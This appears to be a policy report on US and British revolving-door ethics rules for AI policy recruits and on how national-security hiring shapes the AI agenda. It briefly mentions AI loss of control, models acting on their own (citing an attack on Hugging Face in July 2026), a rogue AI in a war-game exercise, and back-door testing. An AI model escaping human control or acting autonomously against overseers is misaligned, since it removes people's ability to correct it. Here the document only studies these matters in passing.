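Section 208 of title 18 forbids an official to work on a government matter that would affect her own finances. If she is negotiating with a company for a job, the law treats the company's finances as hers, so she must recuse herself, giving up all work on matters that would affect them. Ethics regulations generally require recusal after earlier steps too, such as sending the company a CV. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, officials senior enough to file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate.

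Recusal can cover much more than the company's own cases. The Department of Justice concluded in a legal opinion that the word "particular" in section 208 does not limit how many companies a matter can affect, so a rule for a single industry can count as a "particular matter". A chip export official who starts negotiating for a job with an AI company would therefore probably have to stop working on chip rules as well as on that company's licences. If she were negotiating with a think tank, she could usually continue this work, because a think tank rarely has money at stake in such rules.

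*Hiring From the Federal Government* (2024), a law firm's guide, warns that employers may also face legal trouble if they ignore these rules. In 2004 a federal court sentenced Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, to nine months in prison for discussing a job with Boeing while negotiating with the company over tanker aircraft. Boeing's finance chief, who had recruited her, also went to prison.

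### The bans that start when she leaves

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* (Section 207) contains three bans that matter to most recruits from the executive branch. All three forbid former officials from trying to influence the government by contacting it on someone else's behalf.

- The permanent ban covers any matter involving specific parties, such as one company's licence, in which she took a personal and substantial part. It lasts as long as the matter does.
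- The two-year ban covers matters involving specific parties that were pending under her responsibility in her last year of service, even if she never worked on them.
- The one-year ban, or cooling-off period, applies only to senior officials. They may not ask their former agency for any official action, including a change to a general rule.

"Senior" here means generals, admirals and civilians whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of a set executive rate, or about $195,000 in 2025. Cabinet secretaries and the highest-paid White House staff have a two-year cooling-off period, during which they also cannot lobby top political appointees in other agencies.

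The one-year period starts when an official leaves her senior position, which may be before she leaves government. If she spends her last six months in a lower-ranking post at another agency, she has only six months left to wait.

Congress has separate rules for former staff. For a year after leaving, a senior Senate aide may not lobby anyone in the Senate, while a senior aide to a House member is barred only from lobbying that member and the member's staff. Both rules apply to aides who earned at least $130,500, which is 75% of a legislator's salary. An employer that wants a recruit to talk to Congress immediately could therefore get more help from a former House aide than from a former Senate aide.

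### Why a licence differs from a rule

For policy work, the most important question is usually whether a matter involves specific parties, as a licence, contract, grant or lawsuit does. Legislation and industry-wide rules do not, so an official who spent years writing a rule can lobby against it once any cooling-off period has ended.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets these laws for the executive branch, illustrates the difference with examples in *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. In one example, an official drafts a safety rule for a type of medical device that only three or four companies make. The rule is still general because other companies could enter the market. A rule on frontier AI would presumably be general too, even if it currently applied to only five developers.

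A matter can involve specific parties before anyone files an application. For example, if a company asks a regulator for detailed guidance on testing a new product, an official who was substantially involved in giving that guidance may not later represent the company when it applies for approval. A CAISI official who negotiated an agreement to test one developer's model would almost certainly face the same restriction on that agreement.

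The permanent ban covers a whole contract, even if the official worked on only part of it. If she drafted one clause, she may not represent the contractor in a dispute over another. But if the contractor later wins a new contract in open competition, OGE treats the new contract as a different matter, even if the terms are much the same.

The distinction leaves people who make policy freer than those who decide individual cases. The Department of the Interior says the permanent ban is meant to stop former officials from "switching sides" on the same case. It doesn't stop an official who wrote a complicated export rule from selling chip companies her knowledge of which parts are hard to enforce. That knowledge may make her worth more to them than an official who decided a single licence.

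OGE counts a treaty with one country over a piece of land as a matter involving specific parties, but not a trade agreement among 50 countries. Former negotiators face a separate one-year ban on using restricted government information to advise anyone about a treaty still under negotiation. The ban covers private advice as well as lobbying. The law defines a treaty as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, so the ban would not cover advice on a non-binding AI accord.

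### Contacting the government or advising others

Section 207's three main bans do not stop a former official from helping behind the scenes. In one of OGE's examples, a company hires the official who used to manage its research contract. She may legally write a paper explaining whom the company should approach at her old agency and what to tell them to get more money. Similarly, a recruit in her cooling-off period could tell a colleague which export official to call.

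A former official may help a think tank draft a comment to her former agency on a proposed rule, but she should not sign it or arrange for officials to know it is hers. Staying silent in a meeting may not protect her either. Office of Government Ethics rules treat a paid adviser who attends a meeting with her former agency as trying to influence it if the company she advises introduces her as its adviser on the subject. A conversation with her former boss at a party also counts if she brings up the case.

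A former official can still do much of a think tank's ordinary work. She can publish an article in a newspaper or journal. She can also speak at a large public conference, and debate a serving official there, as long as the government (or, for the one-year ban, her former agency) doesn't sponsor it and many people from elsewhere attend. The bans on former executive branch officials do not cover contact with members of Congress or their staff. But if somebody from her old agency joins a meeting with them to present the agency's position, she may have to stop arguing her case.

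The cooling-off period does not apply to employees of universities or state governments who contact their former agency on their employer's behalf. A research centre inside a university could therefore send a former senior official to her old agency a year earlier than an independent think tank could. Former officials may also give an agency purely scientific or technical information under procedures it accepts, even on matters under the permanent ban. For example, a former CAISI engineer might be able to explain a test result to the agency, but she couldn't argue that the model should pass.

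### Procurement, defence and intelligence

The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012) notes that procurement officials face more than limits on lobbying. Under 41 U.S.C. 2104, an official who had a leading part in awarding or managing a contract worth over $10 million may not take pay from the contractor for a year. This is stricter than section 207 because it also bars behind-the-scenes work. The official may still work for a division or affiliate of the contractor that does not make similar products. While in office, procurement officials must also report any approach from a bidder about a job and either reject it or withdraw from the procurement.

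Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act adds limits for senior defence officials. Lieutenant generals, vice admirals and anyone above them may not lobby the executive branch on Defense Department matters for two years. One- and two-star officers have to wait one year, and the same periods apply to civilians of equivalent rank. The section defines lobbying to include research and planning for other people's lobbying contacts. A retired general at an AI company may therefore be barred from preparation that section 207 allows.

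For intelligence officers, the main additional limit concerns foreign governments. 50 U.S.C. 3073a bars people who held certain sensitive posts from doing security or intelligence work for a foreign government, or for a company it controls or mainly finances, for 30 months after they leave those posts. The ban is permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia. The law also applies to work for allies, so a recently retired officer who wanted to advise the British AI Security Institute on security would need to check whether her old post was covered.

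Most people who have had access to highly classified intelligence must, for the rest of their lives, submit relevant writing for government review before publishing it. The review, which is meant to catch classified information, can take weeks for an article and much longer for a book. The Supreme Court decided in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that a former officer who publishes without review may lose her earnings from the work even if it contained no secrets. A think tank that hires her to comment quickly on AI incidents should find out how long her old agency takes to review short pieces.

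### A timetable for an invented official

Suppose a career senior executive at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves on 31 January 2027. She helped write the rules on exporting AI chips. She also ruled on an AI company's application to ship chips to its data centre abroad and supervised staff who handled similar applications from other companies.

If she starts negotiating with the AI company on Tuesday 1 December 2026, she has to notify her ethics office by Friday 4 December. She should also stop working on the company's licence and, most likely, on the chip rules. The table shows what happens after she leaves.

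| From | At a think tank | At the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | May publish on chip rules, brief Congress and draft comments for colleagues to send. May not ask BIS for anything on the think tank's behalf. | May lobby Congress and advise colleagues on the chip rules, and even on the licence she decided. May not ask BIS for anything on the company's behalf. |
| 1 February 2028 | May lobby BIS on the chip rules. | May lobby BIS on the chip rules and on genuinely new licence applications. |
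| 1 February 2029 | May contact officials about other companies' licences that her staff were handling when she left, if she took no part in them. | The same. |
| Never | May not lobby any federal agency or court on anyone's behalf about the licence she decided. | The same. |

"Never" means until the matter is over. If the company asks to amend its licence in 2030, that is probably the same matter. An application to ship different chips to another country might be a new one, but she should ask the ethics office before assuming that it is.

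During her cooling-off period, she may still ask the White House or the Defense Department to support a change to the chip rules, because she worked at neither. She may also contact CAISI about testing policy, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency Components for Purposes of 18 U.S.C. 207(c)* lists BIS and NIST, CAISI's parent body, as separate parts of the Commerce Department for this purpose. If she had run BIS as a presidential appointee on the Executive Schedule (the pay scale for top political posts), this separation would not apply, and the restriction would cover the whole department for a year.

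During the same year, she may not help a foreign government influence American officials, even privately. If the government hosting the company's data centre asked her how to persuade Washington to allow more chips, she would have to refuse. She may never disclose classified information and should get advice before using what she learned from other companies' licence files.

If she is a lawyer, professional rules generally forbid her from doing any work for the company on the licence without the government's consent, so the table would overstate what she may do on her first day.

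### Moving into government

Section 208 also applies to a person who joins the government from an AI company and still owns shares in it. She can sell her shares, recuse herself from matters that affect their value, or ask for a waiver. OGE's exemptions cover only small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company involved in a particular case. An engineer with $500,000 in her old employer's shares could do little useful work on AI policy until she sold most of them.

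Selling assets may lead to a large tax bill. An official can ask the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) for a certificate that lets her postpone capital gains tax if she puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. In August 2025, OGE published guidance for agencies on harder cases, including stakes in family-owned companies that an official has to sell privately. Special government employees, who serve for at most 130 days a year, can't get these certificates.

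Officials may also have to recuse themselves from matters involving a former employer, even after selling all their financial interests in it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, these recusals are temporary and generally cover only matters involving specific parties. Someone who left OpenAI in January and sold her shares could therefore help write a rule for all frontier developers in February, but she generally could not work on OpenAI's testing agreement for a year unless her agency authorised it. A critic might reasonably see her work on the rule as the bigger risk, since she may still share her old colleagues' views about what companies should have to do.

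In January 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate whether Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, had broken section 208 by issuing a prosecution policy. The group alleged that the policy helped the digital asset industry and affected his own financial interests. This is an allegation rather than a finding, but it shows why officials who set policy for an industry should first deal with their investments in it.

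Section 209 makes it a crime for an official to accept a salary for government work from anyone but the government, and for anyone else to pay it. An AI company therefore can't add to the government salary of an engineer who leaves to join CAISI. It can pay her what it owed her for past work, but a special bonus for employees who enter government would be legally risky for both the company and the employee. Section 209 does not apply to special government employees or to officials who serve without pay, and the law also allows outside pay on IPA assignments.

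Special government employees must follow section 208, and senior ones also face the one-year ban after leaving if they worked on 60 or more days in their last year of service. Even a short day counts, so in OGE's example the ban applies to a highly paid committee member who works two hours on each of 65 days. An agency that wants to spare an outside expert the ban therefore has to track how many days the expert works, rather than how many hours.

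### The missing ethics pledge

Earlier presidents added to these laws by making their appointees sign an ethics pledge. President Biden's pledge barred new appointees for two years from matters involving specific parties linked to their former employers or clients. It also extended senior appointees' cooling-off period to two years. For the first year after they left government, they could not help others behind the scenes to lobby officials they were barred from contacting themselves.

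President Trump revoked that pledge on his first day back in office in January 2025, and apparently no presidential pledge is in force in December 2026. OGE would be expected to explain a new pledge to agencies, but its list of advisories up to 30 November 2026 includes none about a replacement. A president can introduce a pledge at any time, so recruiters should check again before relying on this.

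### The British system

Britain relies on advice about individual jobs, and ignoring that advice is not a crime. Former ministers and the most senior officials must seek approval for new work for two years after they leave. Reviewers can recommend a waiting period or conditions, usually including a two-year ban on lobbying the government. In October 2025 the government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which critics had long called toothless. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior officials. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now lose their severance pay. Recruits have to wait for a decision, but reviewers can tailor conditions to a particular AI company, including limits on private advice, which section 207 mostly does not restrict.

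### How well the rules work

Prosecutions are rare. OGE's yearly surveys cover all the main conflict-of-interest crimes, including those committed in office. The *2002 Conflict of Interest Prosecution Survey* (Comstock, 2003) counted ten new prosecutions and the *2004 Conflict of Interest Prosecution Survey* (Glynn, 2005) counted six, when the government had nearly two million civilian employees outside the postal service. These figures are old, but OGE's survey for 2025, published on 30 November 2026, covers more recent cases.

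The low number of prosecutions could mean that most people obey the rules or that few violations come to light. An illegal phone call usually leaves little evidence, and the official who takes it may be a friend of the caller. Prosecutors also have to prove that the caller was trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf. Still, many former officials probably obey even a weakly enforced criminal law, especially if they need to keep a security clearance or a law licence.

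Compliance with disclosure rules has recently worsened. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) reported that officials never filed 418 of the public financial disclosures due in 2025, up from 110 in 2024. The share of special government employees who met the requirement to disclose publicly fell from 100% to 82%. Agencies also issued more waivers of section 208. A missing form does not prove that an official had a conflict of interest, and a waiver can be justified. But without the forms, ethics staff and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official should have recused herself. This matters in AI policy because many newcomers to the field own shares.

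### Would longer bans help?

Supporters of longer bans want to make former officials' contacts less valuable. The study of former Senate staff in the previous section suggests that clients pay for access. If a former official has to wait five years, many of the people she knew will have left their jobs before she may call them. Companies would then have less reason to hire her for her contacts and more reason to consider her other skills.

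A longer contact ban would do less to deter an official from treating a future employer leniently, because the company could still reward her with a well-paid job that involves no contact with the government. To prevent this, the law would have to bar her from taking the job, as 41 U.S.C. 2104 does for some procurement officials. That would be a much greater sacrifice than a contact ban for someone whose expertise is useful to only a few companies.

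Opponents argue that longer bans would deter good people from entering government. Congress took this concern into account in section 207, which lets OGE waive the one-year ban for some senior positions if an agency would otherwise struggle to find qualified people and the waiver would not create a risk of undue influence. An AI engineer who plans to spend two years in government has more to lose from a five-year ban than a career official close to retirement.

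*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared American states with and without restrictions on what utility regulators could do after leaving. Regulators in states with restrictions were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterward, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may not have caused all of these differences, because states may have adopted them after scandals or because their regulators were already different. The findings may also not apply to AI, which is a newer and less settled field than electricity regulation.

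Trump's first administration could have provided a better test, because its pledge banned appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years. Trump revoked the pledge as he left office in January 2021, before anyone had been under the ban for the full five years.

Longer bans might hurt AI governance employers less than they fear. In the earlier model, which uses invented figures, a senior hire scores 1.9 if 40% of her output comes from contacts that lose their value after two years. A one-year ban on using any of them would lower her score to 1.8, and a two-year ban would lower it to 1.6. A five-year ban would lower it no further, because the contacts would have no value after the second year anyway. But if the important decisions were certain to come in two years, a two-year ban would cut her score by 40%, from 0.75 to 0.45. An employer with very short AI timelines therefore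 has more reason to oppose longer bans, or to hire people for their knowledge rather than their contacts.

Researchers could use OGE's waivers to study whether the bans deter recruits. They could measure how the number of qualified applicants for a position changed after it received a waiver, and compare that with the change for similar positions that never had one. If waivers made little difference to applications for technical posts, the case against a somewhat longer ban would be weaker. The result would be weak evidence about the longest proposed bans, though, because a five-year ban may deter far more people than a one-year ban.

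## How recruiting from national security changes the AI agenda

Former officials can change which AI problems their new employers work on, even if they obey every rule on lobbying. Critics fear that recruits from defence and intelligence turn AI policy into security policy, with more secrecy, more attention to China and less to ordinary harms such as unfair hiring software. This may be true of only some organisations, and some may have changed their agendas before the recruits arrived.

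### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization means treating an issue as a threat that calls for exceptional measures. The best-known theory of it is set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which describes declaring a threat as a "speech act". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that saying the words is itself an action, as it is when someone makes a promise or names a ship. A president who calls AI a threat to national survival is therefore asking for permission to act as well as describing a danger.

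The theory divides such an act into five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Whoever declares the threat | A minister, a commission, the head of an AI company |
| Referent object | What has to survive | The United States, or humanity |
| Existential threat | The danger to its survival | A Chinese lead in military AI, or AI systems nobody can stop |
| Audience | The people who have to accept the claim | Legislators, senior officials, voters |
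| Extraordinary measures | Steps outside normal politics | Secret rules, emergency spending, sabotage of a rival's data centres |

The act succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim firmly enough for emergency measures to seem legitimate. The government need not take those measures, and the danger need not be real, so a false alarm that persuades Congress counts as a success.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions both policies that treat AI as an emergency and policies that regulate it by ordinary means. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report how they trained and tested them. Aircraft and drug makers have similar duties,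 so a government can impose such a rule without declaring an emergency.

In the 1998 theory of securitisation, an attempt to present an issue as a security threat is more likely to succeed if it follows the usual form of a security argument, if the speaker has authority with the audience and if the threat resembles ones people already fear. A retired general who warns Congress about AI-designed weapons meets all three conditions. That makes her useful to an organisation that wants stricter rules, and it is also why critics worry about her.

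Stritzel (2007) finds the theory's main ideas often too vague and partly contradictory. The executive order of June 2026 shows the difficulty. It frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and sets up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Classified testing is routine at the National Security Agency (NSA) but unusual for a commercial product, so careful observers could disagree about whether the measure is extraordinary.

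People without security careers also present AI as a security threat. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An organisation that argues this way has tried to securitize AI before hiring anyone from national security.

### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. A threat-based speaker names a danger to survival, usually from an adversary, and uses it to justify secrecy or unconstrained action. A risk-based speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions and safety margins. If a model can help design pathogens, the threat-based speaker might call for a secret programme to stay ahead of China, while the risk-based speaker might call for safety tests and checks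 on DNA orders. In normal politics, a speaker would weigh the cost of those tests against the model's benefits for medicine.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared how American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*) talk about AI in 25 texts. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each label appeared and which labels appeared together.

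The clearest contrast is between Biden's order and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.7% of the labels in the commission's report and 1.6% of those in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.3% in the report and 20.3% in the order. Most of the technical organisations and experts treated humanity, rather than the United States, as what needed protecting. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as a matter of normal politics.

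The sample can't be used to estimate how common either way of speaking is, because the researchers chose government texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Security language was bound to be frequent in those texts. A text's subject may also explain its language better than its origin does. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the labels in a report from the Congressional Research Service, a non-partisan research office, but that report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The study's count of 696 references to China in the commission's 2019 interim report also seems high, and may come from the far longer final report.

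Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at a non-profit focused on global catastrophic risks, which also supported their research. They prefer risk-based language because it leaves more room for cooperation, but acknowledge that it can make people feel permanently insecure. They suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language and the party in power may too. They did not look at who wrote the texts, so their results cannot show what a recruit from the security services would change.

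### Do veterans change the agenda, or does the agenda attract them?

Critics often confuse two explanations for why organisations that employ security veterans focus on security. One is that veterans change the agenda, because they propose what they know, hire people like themselves and give their concerns more authority. The other is that organisations already worried about China or biological weapons look for people who understand those subjects. If the second explanation accounts for most of the pattern, an employer who avoids veterans will lose their skills and keep much the same agenda.

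Both can be true of the same organisation, but the order of events gives some evidence. Congress put American competitiveness first in the National Security Commission on AI's list of topics before the commission had any staff. In 2025, the people who redirected American AI policy included three who had not made careers in security: the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had run a Wall Street firm, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who were technology investors.

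A researcher could test the claims by comparing 20 think tanks that hired a senior security official with 20 similar ones that did not. Readers who don't know which think tanks made the hires would sort by subject everything both groups published in the two years before the hires and the two years after. Suppose work on China rises from 20% to 40% of output in the first group and from 20% to 35% in the second. The hires would then explain about five points of the first group's 20-point rise. If the first group's share had begun to grow faster a year before the hires, even those five points might reflect a decision the organisations had already made.

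Job advertisements would also help, since they show what an employer wanted before it met the recruit, such as a security clearance and knowledge of Chinese industry. Departures for reasons unrelated to the work, such as illness, would be especially informative. If a think tank's work on China falls after its former intelligence officer leaves, while similar think tanks keep theirs up, she was probably the reason for some of that work.

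### The renamed institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Only Britain replaced it with "security", but the names alone don't reliably show how much each institute shifted its focus to security.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. He was largely right. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) points out that the institute already aimed to tackle chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control.

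The institute's mandate did become narrower. According to eWeek, it had set out in 2023 to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, but the government now said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Experts were "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, but he did not say that any of the institute's staff or money would move to them.

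The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute itself works with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess models' scientific abilities. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, took this partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. Kyle warned in his letter of risks from "the models themselves", so loss of control remained one of the institute's concerns. Neither he nor the press release gave the number of institute staff who came from security careers.

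The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) dates the American change to 3 June 2025. Lutnick presented it partly as a retreat from security arguments, and CIO Dive reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet most of the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* concern security or competition. They include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, looking for hidden back doors in adversaries' systems, opposing burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five priorities for the centre, including tracking competition with China, but none mentioned workers or civil rights.

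Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the same core mission under a new name. The centre continued to test for dangerous abilities, which fits MacKenzie's description, but the change in its international role fits Carvao's. In November 2024 the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whereas its successor is supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules.

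The centre was renamed for the second time in 2026, after an order for agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines both terms as the same technologies, so this change was only in name.

A more important change came between the two renamings. In June 2026, reports emerged that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test results, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House to object. The centre's director had lost his job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported. By October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials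 to move to White House*.

### Secrecy and neglected harms

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* classifies the whole cyber benchmarking process, including the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into a power company could help someone else do it. But this much secrecy may prevent outside specialists from finding out whether the government set the threshold too high.

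Budd supports the NSA's involvement but wants the centre to publish as much as it can. He notes that its public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped businesses avoid unsafe models. On 17 July, after the reported order, NIST (2026) released a test of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was fairly balanced. It judged the model to be probably the most capable with downloadable weights when it came out, and similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier. But if the government publishes results only for Chinese models, people will hear much more about their faults than about those of American models.

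Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration's security framing overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If a welfare office used AI to detect fraud, testers concerned with national security would ask whether a foreign government could break into the system. They might never ask whether the system wrongly cuts off disabled claimants, or whether staff who notice the errors can overrule it.

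The president's Super Intelligence Force is weak evidence against Toh's claim. An intelligence chief runs it, but its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force will also deal with consumer and public interest groups, and its recommendations will show whether those groups had any effect.

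### Race logic

Race logic is the belief that a country has to develop AI as fast as possible because its rival will. A simple game with invented figures shows what it assumes. Two governments each decide whether to test a new model for six months or release it at once:

- If both test, each gains 3.
- If only one tests, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4.
- If neither tests, each gains 2.

Releasing at once is better whatever the rival does, so both governments skip the tests and gain 2 instead of 3.

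Now suppose a country that releases a system without testing it has accidents that lower its own payoff by *c*. If the rival tests, releasing untested yields 4 − *c*, compared with 3 for testing. If the rival doesn't test, it yields 2 − *c*, compared with 1. When *c* is greater than 1, testing is better in both cases, even for a government that completely distrusts its rival. If the accidents mainly hurt other countries, each government still has a reason to skip testing, and only an agreement between them would remove it.

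A recruit's background could affect which of these numbers she asks about. A China strategist will probably concentrate on what the United States loses by coming second, while an officer who has investigated weapons failures is more likely to ask about *c*.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that national rivalry can make governments less careful and agreements harder to reach. Secrecy adds to the problem, because two countries can hardly agree on a limit if neither will say how it measures a model's abilities.

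In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that talk of a race was already weakening safety standards. They started with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate how many people a technology might kill, and society should decide how many deaths to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

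Engineers turn such limits into targets. In one common scheme, a safety system at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the lowest level once in ten. Engineers then write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use and environment. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers have borrowed the term but dropped the numerical target and the specific use. A developer may promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what probability it would accept. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. An official who recognizes the term "safety case" could approve a targeting system based on a general test that hardly resembles combat.

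Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organisations. They want the armed forces to keep their established standards. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". If they are right, employers should want recruits who have spent their careers applying those standards.

Their article supports its argument with examples, but doesn't measure whether safety thresholds fell or whether traditionally tested systems fail less often. They also treat the danger of models acting on their own as speculative, which is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer releasing a general-purpose model has no single use to write a safety case for, so it needs broad tests before release. An army that later wants to use the model to choose targets needs a safety case for that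 use.

### Money, authority and caution

Security agencies have resources that civilian AI offices lack. The think tank IFP estimates that the American centre has an operating budget of $15 million and needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre's officials closer to the president could bring more money and prominence, but officials who depend on the White House for money may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. Transformer notes that a law establishing the centre would give it some protection from political pressure.

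Security agencies also have legal powers and influence with officials, but their habits of caution are less dependable. Nearly all respondents to the AI Risk Barometer survey wanted humans to control nuclear launches, yet the Pentagon's 2026 strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment. An employer therefore can't assume that a recruit from a security agency will be careful.

Security officials have sometimes chosen restraint, most clearly over biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 after a review by the National Security Council. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review and supported ending the US biological weapons program, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff were much less willing to give it up. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

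Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. They think AI policy could develop similarly, with states first acting alone out of self-interest and negotiating later. For example, a government might make companies guard their models against Chinese spies, which would also help keep the models from terrorists.

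The comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention has two weaknesses. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The United States also had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones, whereas AI is useful for almost everything an army or a company does. Security officials are therefore most likely to accept limits on uses of AI that would help their enemies more than their own country.

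The United States and China have both endorsed at least one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had urged the United States to seek this commitment, though the commission may not have influenced the two leaders. Neither country can check the other's compliance.

### What a recruiter can do

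Nobody appears to have tested safeguards against a security-dominated agenda in AI policy organisations, so the evidence for each one is indirect.

An employer can write down its agenda before it starts recruiting. A think tank might reserve 30% of its research time for workers' rights and civil liberties, and require its director to explain any cut in writing. The main evidence for setting the agenda first is the National Security Commission on AI, whose mandate favoured competition before it had any staff. A fixed share could protect work that has stopped being useful, so the think tank should review it every year.

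Mixed teams are more likely to raise a neglected harm. Biden's order and the commission's report give some support for this, since they describe the same technology in very different terms. But the official bodies behind them had different mandates, which may explain the difference better than the people involved do. A civil rights lawyer who comments on a colonel's finished draft will probably change little, so she should lead some projects and be able to demand written answers to her objections.

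Recruits from diplomacy can help when dealing with a danger requires a rival's cooperation. In RAND's exercise, participants wanted China's rapid help if a rogue AI was responsible for the attack. An organisation that employs only former officers may have nobody who knows how to ask for such help, or what China would want in return. But diplomats also spend their careers serving one country's interests, so hiring them does not guarantee that anyone will speak for the rest of the world.

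Publishing the reasoning behind a conclusion lets outsiders find mistakes. Budd's letter supports doing so, arguing that open findings help other researchers, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI on faith. A think tank can publish its assumptions, its evidence and what would change its conclusions, while withholding details that would help an attacker. If a conclusion depends on classified material, a reviewer who has a clearance and did not work on the project could check whether the material supports it.

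Editors can also check whether a draft's argument depends on a race with China. E-International Relations suggests asking whose security is at stake, what threatens it and who is supposed to provide it. An editor could add the question of whether the author would recommend the same policy if China had no advanced AI. A rule that makes companies protect their models from theft would still make sense, because criminals might steal the models too. A proposal to shorten safety tests so that the United States stays ahead would not, and its author would have to show how large the American lead is and what harm losing it would do.
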